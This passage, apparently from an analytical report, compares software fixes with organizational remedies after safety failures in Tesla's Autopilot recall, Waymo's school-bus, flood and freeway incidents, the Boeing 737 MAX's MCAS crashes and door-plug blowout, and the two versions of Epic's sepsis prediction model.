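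Mueller and colleagues studied 14 drivers, 12 of them men, which is too few to show how two million owners behave, and they did not measure crashes. A separate study of 29 people in Volvos offers some evidence on the effect of improved reminders. IIHS reports that drivers with the updated version still spent more than 30% of their time on other activities while using the system. The researchers had also changed how they recruited volunteers, so they couldn't tell whether the update had made any difference.

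### Limiting the roads and changing the name

Tesla could have relied less on attentive drivers by restricting where Autopilot works. Its recall report states that Autosteer, when used without its city-streets feature, is intended for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic. The remedy only added stricter checks on other roads and did not include a built-in limit like those the NTSB has asked carmakers for.

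A fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 illustrates the difference between adding warnings and limiting where Autosteer can be used. A Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway with cross traffic. More warnings might have made the driver look up in time. A software limit would have kept Autosteer off on that road, so the driver would have had to steer.

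Limiting Autopilot to motorways would not have prevented every crash in EA22002. Cars also hit emergency vehicles on motorways and slide on wet ones, and NHTSA's summary doesn't divide the 467 crashes by type of road. People might not drive more safely on rural roads without Autopilot, though they would know that they had to do the driving themselves. Safety experts told the Associated Press in 2024 that NHTSA could still require such a limit.

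California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead challenged Tesla's product names, in a case it brought in November 2023. NHTSA had noted that "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself, while other makers use words like "assist" or "team". *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month.

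Tesla complied, and by 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The credible threat of lost sales led the company to make this change within about two months, although the case had taken two years. It is unclear whether the change prevents crashes. A new name may give buyers more realistic expectations, but existing owners of the recalled cars have known the feature as Autopilot for years, and the department published no data on how they drive.

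The ruling may have led Tesla to do more than the state required. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reports that Tesla has dropped Autosteer from new cars and suggests that the California case played a part. Removing the feature would prevent its misuse in those cars, which no warning can guarantee. But buyers who want the car to steer may choose FSD, which also requires the driver to watch the road. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software fixes*.

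## Waymo's software fix for stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so a remedy for its cars can't depend on an attentive driver, as most of Tesla's remedies did. Waymo also owns the whole fleet and can update every car without waiting for customers. A model fix should therefore be more likely to work at Waymo than almost anywhere else.

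Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow for a school bus and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature keeps the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and made the car drive on.

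### The committees behind the fix

The first such event that Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. In October, engineers investigated a rise in these events, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix instead of waiting for the next regular release. Waymo sent it to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, a second body, the Safety Board, reviewed the problem and decided to recall the software in 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction.

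The remedy was a model fix, but organizational measures produced it. Someone had to monitor how the cars behaved, and a committee needed the authority to interrupt the release schedule. Uber, by contrast, had cameras before the Tempe crash but rarely looked at the footage. Waymo's committee acted 38 days after the first known event, and the last car had the new software 18 days later. However, Waymo's pre-release checks had not kept the August software off the road. The company also did not act entirely on its own initiative, because NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report from Atlanta.

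### Further violations in Austin

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District that it had put software updates in place to resolve the issue. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's reply of 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 1 December, after a 20th citation, the district made its videos public, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

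Some of the cars in the five later violations may still have been running the old software, so those violations don't prove that the fix failed. In its recall report, Waymo ties only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November. If that count is right, the fault disappeared as the rollout finished. At the earlier pace, Waymo would have expected about four more such citations in the school days before it filed the report on 10 December, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. This evidence is weaker because Waymo itself decided which violations had this cause.

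Other causes seem to have existed from the start. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. Correcting the rule about blocking buses would not help a car that couldn't detect the signals.

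### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The best-documented violation after the fix occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. A school bus had stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hurting anyone.

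According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car had stopped and was waiting, then moved because a human agent gave it wrong information, a kind of error the hotfix did not address. The software also contributed, because it could not determine whether the bus's signals were active and was designed to proceed on a single answer. Waymo could take organizational measures, such as training its agents better or requiring a second opinion. It could also program the car to stay stopped whenever it detects a possible stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer, though the car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No".

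### What the recall query shows so far

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars, as it had done for Tesla's Autopilot remedy. The regulator found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number is not public.

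A majority of incidents coming after the fix is weaker evidence that it failed than it sounds, because the period after the fix was longer. About 13 weeks of the school year had passed when the rollout ended, and roughly 36 more school weeks passed before the query. Weekly incidents could have fallen by 60%, and most incidents would still have come after the fix.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. At the earlier rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. Unless the district stopped checking its bus cameras or issuing citations, violations have fallen sharply.

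But March is four months after the fix. If the incidents ended when the citations did, most of them must have happened in the 15 or so school weeks between mid-November and the end of March, compared with 13 weeks before the update. The weekly number would then have hardly changed at first, and a later improvement would explain most of the drop. This rough calculation ignores changes in fleet size. People were also probably watching for Waymo cars more closely after the Austin videos came out, which would raise the later count.

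Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Texas television station that the November updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)), but he gave no figures. People do pass school buses illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles drove past the same bus as a Waymo car, four of them before it did. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo cars and human drivers. Even if Waymo's cars did better, that would not show that the fix had worked, since they might have been better than people before it.

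Investigators need to know why each car moved off to determine whether the fix failed. Waymo's logs should record whether the software had again calculated that the car was blocking the bus. One clear case from an updated car would prove that the fault had recurred. If the software instead missed the lights, or a remote agent released the car, the hotfix worked and the hazard had other causes. Engineers could also replay the incidents on the August software, the hotfix and later versions, because a routine release created the fault and another could bring it back.

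It is harder to measure how much the fix helped. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, but mileage is a poor guide to how often the cars met a stopped school bus. The staged rollout created a comparison group for only 12 days, a period in which Austin would normally have seen two or three violations. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency intends to identify the causes of the later incidents, which should at least show whether they came from the fault Waymo tried to fix or from a different one.

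### The restriction Waymo refused

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed deeper software updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said that it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

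The restriction would have worked regardless of the cause, whether that was the old fault, a hidden stop sign or the remote agent's mistake, which happened well within the morning hours. It would also have been easy to define, because school timetables are known in advance.

A shutdown would have stopped Waymo's service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who may crash more often. An IIHS report found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% below that of human drivers, but cautioned that differences in reporting make such comparisons difficult (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*). If the same is true in Austin, a shutdown might have caused more injuries than it prevented.

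That argument depends on how dangerous it is to pass a stopped bus, which nobody has measured. Waymo reports no collisions from the recalled behaviour, but 12 cited violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 22% per violation, and the person hit would probably be a child. Waymo could have offered a compromise, such as routing its cars away from bus stops at pick-up times, but it had little financial reason to, because the district's citations carried fines of $300, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

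### Flooded roads and freeway construction zones

Waymo did restrict its service in 2026, when its cars drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes. The results varied with how much driving Waymo stopped.

| Hazard | Operating restriction | Software fix | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | None | 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
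| Flooded roads | Limits based on weather and maps, from 20 April 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 | Cars stuck in Atlanta in May and San Francisco in November |
| Freeway construction zones | Temporary limits in April 2026, then a halt to freeway service in May | 16–29 June 2026 | Seven cars in closed lanes on 18 May, before the halt. A new recall in November |

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It did not yet have a permanent fix, and in a letter of 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, told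 the company to describe one (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)).

A month after the restriction began, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a warning, and several Waymo cars got stuck. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a video journalist's ride in one of them. The car stopped in water three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. That may be a different fault from the one in the recall, in which the car detects the water and slows but does not stop. Waymo suspended service in the city.

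By November, Waymo was acting earlier. It tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and cut the number of cars on the road in advance. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and water disabled another, before Waymo paused the whole service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

The freeway problem began in April, when six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding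 another hazard. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

That second restriction took the robotaxi service off freeways altogether, so nobody had to predict where the next closure would be. Engineers had about a month to improve how the cars recognise construction zones and to make them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and readmitted passengers in Phoenix on 29 July.

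The June software did not prevent the hazard from recurring. In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing three cars that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, with no remedy ready, and kept its cars off freeways (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The company has not published the cause, so this could be the old fault or a new one.

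After the first construction-zone recall, Koopman, who also criticised Tesla's recall, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had again relied on a quick fix that failed. In the terms used earlier, this would be a repeat by the organization, in which the company corrects the version of the problem it has just seen and resumes driving before it knows how far the problem extends. The events in Phoenix and the Bay Area fit that description, as does the letter telling Austin that the updates were in place on the day the rollout began.

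Some new failures were likely, however well Waymo was run. Its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, the company told FOX Business in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, and it had offered freeway rides in Phoenix only since the end of 2025. The 13 events in April and May also came in clusters, so they may represent only a few separate failures. But Waymo had chosen to resume freeway service in the summer after simulation and testing, which did not reveal that its cars would still enter closed lanes.

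## The Boeing 737 MAX: software redesign and reform of certification

MCAS, the flight-control function involved in two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, followed fixed rules that engineers had written and used no machine learning. The case is useful here because Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, tried both software and organizational remedies, and investigators documented what happened in unusual detail.

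Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA responded with a procedure for pilots. Boeing did not yet have new software ready when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing then redesigned MCAS, and Congress and the FAA changed how the government supervises the company.

### How one faulty sensor pushed the nose down

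The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In a few unusual situations, such as near a stall, this makes the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct the feel. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

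In its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020) describes how this function could overpower the pilots in normal flight:

1. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one of them. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair had left a replacement sensor wrongly calibrated, and nobody noticed.
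2. A sensor like this still has sound wiring, so the aircraft's computers treat its reading as valid. MCAS therefore acted as if the nose were dangerously high.
3. It moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about nine seconds.
4. The pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again, because the false reading was still there.
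5. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from wherever it already was. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. The pilots could have disabled it with a pair of cut-out switches, but they had probably never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 for permission to leave it out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed.

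Boeing used a single sensor because its analysis had classed MCAS as non-hazardous, and it had used single sensors for other functions of that kind without trouble (Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*). In June 2016, a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and an engineer assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, another engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

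### A directive to pilots between the two crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with using the cut-out switches, if the stabiliser moved without a command and certain warnings appeared. The FAA called this organizational measure an interim action and also told Boeing to work on the software. The choice was therefore whether airlines should keep flying the MAX while Boeing did that work.

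The FAA had some reason to think the procedure would work. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same false reading, used the cut-out switches and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it. One success was weak evidence for that conclusion, since the next crew to face the same failure had crashed.

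The directive also didn't mention MCAS, because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have led pilots to troubleshoot MCAS when they should have been dealing with the stabiliser. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It required no training, and the signs of a failing MCAS differed from those of the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned to recognise. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

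Boeing had assumed pilots would need four seconds to respond to a false activation. The NTSB found that this assumption ignored the many other warnings a bad sensor sets off at the same time. The House Transportation Committee also cites a doctoral dissertation that concluded startled pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would result in 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019)). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX immediately.

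Even this estimate was probably far too low. It implies one fatal accident for roughly every 310 aircraft over their working lives. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so the chance of a crash in the four months after the directive should have been only 1% or 2%, and lower if the directive helped. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, though the agency declined to discuss the 2018 assessment with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

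The second crash showed that the directive's procedure was not reliable enough to justify keeping the MAX in service until the new software was ready, although one crash can't show whether the directive made pilots somewhat more likely to recover. An operating restriction would have protected passengers regardless of what pilots knew about MCAS. The FAA imposed one on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash, when it grounded the aircraft.

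### The redesigned software

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing's first proposals changed when MCAS would activate and reset, and the FAA then widened the review to the larger system of which MCAS is a part. The main changes were these:

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | It compares both, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
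| It could act again each time the pilot released the trim switch | It acts once per event, and resets only after the angle of attack has fallen |
| It moved the stabiliser by a set amount from any position | It stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked on fewer than 20% of aircraft | The warning works on all of them |

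The FAA also adopted a stricter principle that safe flight after a stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The 2018 directive had relied on a quick response. When Boeing and the FAA applied the principle more widely, they found a very unlikely computer fault that would also have required one. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the resulting bad command.

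Some of the remedies were organizational. Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service, and the sensor's manufacturer added an independent check to its repair manual. Pilots had to complete new training, including simulator sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). Avoiding simulator training had been one of Boeing's main goals for the MAX.

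MCAS is not known to have caused any crash since the MAX returned to service, and a July 2026 Associated Press report still refers only to the original two (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This is strong evidence that the fixes worked only if the old crash rate was high. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial industry estimates that the MAX had had about two catastrophic accidents per million flights when the FAA grounded it. At that rate, the chance of 1.5 million flights without a crash would be about 5%, and 1,000 aircraft making four flights a day would complete that many in about a year. But at the much lower rate in the FAA's 2018 estimate, only about one crash would be expected among 1,500 aircraft flying for six years, so a clean record would prove little.

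The design itself is better evidence, because birds and ground vehicles still damage angle-of-attack sensors, and the new software keeps MCAS from acting on the false readings. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own, a much more independent check than Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. Airlines could add to this evidence by counting how often MCAS has stayed off when a sensor failed in flight since 2020. Sensor failures are the occasions on which the fix could fail, and they are far more common than crashes.

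### Reform of certification

The House committee found causes of the crashes that new software could not remove. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors. For example, Boeing had known since August 2017 that the sensor warning didn't work on most aircraft. It planned to fix the problem in 2020 and didn't tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

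The committee also criticised the FAA for delegating checks to the manufacturer. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees does certification work on the FAA's behalf, including assessing whether new designs meet the rules and issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. These employees represent the regulator but are paid by the company that wants the approval.

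Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also approve the manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties.

The FAA had already taken back some of the certification work it had delegated to Boeing. It made every compliance decision on the MCAS redesign itself, and in 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems.

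The 2020 law was an organizational reform, but it led directly to engineering changes in later models. Before approving the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA required changes to its flight-control software, its crew alerts and an engine anti-ice system that could overheat, and it performed or directly reviewed much of the safety work (FAA (2026), *Statement on Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX-7*). The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October, with an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor. It is the first airliner that the agency has certified to the full extent of the law, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

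The law's effect on Boeing's culture is harder to see. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the law reported that senior managers and other employees had very different views of Boeing's safety culture. Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system, but the panel found that the system's procedures did not make every employee's role clear. It also found that employees who did checks for the FAA could still face retaliation. In April 2024, the FAA issued a rule that requires aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, as airlines already had to.

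### The door plug

By then, another MAX had failed in flight. On 5 January 2024, six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the cabin wall at about 16,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The aircraft landed safely with 177 people on board, eight of whom had minor injuries (CBS News).

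Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug and closed it without replacing the four bolts that hold it in place. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and investigators never found out who closed the plug (Michigan Public (2025)). Boeing's procedures reserved this job for certain technicians, but none of them was working at the time. Nobody filed the required paperwork, so no inspector knew to check the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

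In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug accident was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the process for removing parts. It named the FAA's inadequate oversight and audits as contributing factors (AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*).

Although these causes were organizational, the NTSB recommended both organizational and technical remedies. The organizational ones were structured training and better tracking of removed parts. The NTSB also recommended that Boeing redesign the plug for new aircraft and retrofit those already in service, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. A plug that stays in place when somebody forgets the bolts would protect passengers even if the training fails.

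The accident also suggests that an independent final inspection can miss an earlier assembly mistake that nobody recorded. When Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023, the FAA was issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself instead of delegating the task to Boeing. That didn't prevent the failure, presumably because a finished cabin wall already covered the place where the bolts were missing.

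### Delegation and production limits since the accident

After the blowout, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap is similar to an operating restriction, but it applies to a factory. It reduces the pressure to finish work quickly and the number of aircraft each month in which a mistake could occur. The FAA has since raised the cap in steps, to 47 a month by the summer of 2026.

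The FAA has also returned the final check of new airplanes to Boeing. From September 2025, the two issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports in *After Months of Safety Review, FAA Allows Boeing to Resume Issuing Certificates for New Airplanes* that both found comparable production quality over eight months. On 20 July 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

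Alternating weeks gave the FAA an unusually good comparison for an organizational measure, because both teams checked aircraft from the same factories in the same months. The result suggests that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's. But they knew the FAA was comparing them, and may become less strict now that the trial has ended. The trial also covered only the last stage of production. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors would now have more time to look for defects earlier in production, which is when the door plug error occurred.

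Boeing has been slow to use its new allowance. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in October 2026 that stabilising production at 47 a month was taking longer than expected, but he also said rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. Boeing now aims for 52 a month in the second half of 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, 2026). That depends partly on a new assembly line, which must pass an FAA audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

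### Whether the door plug was a repeat

The claim that the new software ended the MCAS fault is well supported. It is less certain that an organizational weakness remained and caused the door plug blowout. That would require the MCAS crashes and the blowout to share an underlying weakness, and there is some evidence that they do. In both cases, Boeing's internal checks failed to catch a dangerous error, and investigators faulted the FAA's oversight. The expert panel's findings also support a shared weakness, and they are separate evidence because the panel did not investigate the door plug.

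A sceptic could reply that the two events have too little in common. Engineers made the MCAS errors years earlier, when they misjudged how pilots would react, and the company then withheld information about the system. The missing bolts were a factory lapse involving different people and procedures. The FAA also oversees design and production separately, so "inadequate oversight" is too broad a label to link the two events.

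This objection is strong because the NTSB's statement of probable cause concerns training and supervision on the factory floor, and does not mention concealment or faulty assumptions about pilots. The blowout was also not a fair test of all the reforms, because the 2020 law mainly covered how the FAA approves designs, and the rule on safety management systems did not yet exist.

The door plug blowout has more in common with the 787's production problems. Both arose in the factories, and the FAA had acted on the 787 less than two years before the blowout. It is easier to argue that Boeing repeated a failure if the weakness is its control of production rather than its safety culture in general. That narrower claim is also easier to test as output rises, because another aircraft leaving the factory with unrecorded work would clearly count against the reforms.

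## The Epic sepsis model: a retrained product and hospital oversight

Boeing controlled both its software and its factories, whereas control of a hospital's AI tool is split between vendor and hospital. The vendor can rebuild the model, but the hospital decides whether to install it, when it should raise an alarm and who must respond. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, has rebuilt its sepsis model once since 2018, and researchers have tested both versions on hundreds of thousands of patients.

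Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Epic's model calculates a score every 15 minutes from information already in the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. If the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, an alert prompts doctors or nurses to check the patient.

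### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. Four measures describe how the model did:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. It flagged 843 of the 2,552, or 33%.
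- **Specificity** is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone, which was 83%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who really have sepsis, which was 12%.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Version 1 got 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

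The low predictive value follows from the other figures. In 1,000 hospitalisations, 70 patients have sepsis and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 930, or 158 false alarms. Only 23 of the 181 alerts, about one in eight, are right. Even a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in only about 40% of its alerts, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to one.

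Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic's developers had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 therefore learned to find patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognised. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

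Two later studies of version 1 support his explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that Cull and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 when they identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. Kamran and colleagues got 0.62 with a clinical definition. When they counted only scores from before treatment began, which removed hints from the doctors' own actions, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

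### Version 2 and its first large test

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. Version 1 added up risk factors with fixed weights, while version 2 combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with a clinical one, Sepsis-3. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection strongly enough to order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organ-failure score rises by at least two points around the same time.

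*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just switched to version 2 and tuned it to their own patients. For each system, the study measured the model's performance at the score threshold where it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
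|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The share of alerts that were correct depended on how common sepsis was at a hospital, not only on the model's AUROC. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

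The researchers also kept version 1 running in the background on the same patients, which makes this one of the fairest tests of a model fix among the cases so far. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and version 2's was higher at every one. Version 1 would have given staff six to 13 false alarms for each correct alert, compared with three to seven for version 2.

The comparison is probably biased somewhat towards version 2, because staff saw only that version's alerts, and an alert might have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. If that had happened often, recorded sepsis should have become more common after the switch, but it stayed at its historical level.

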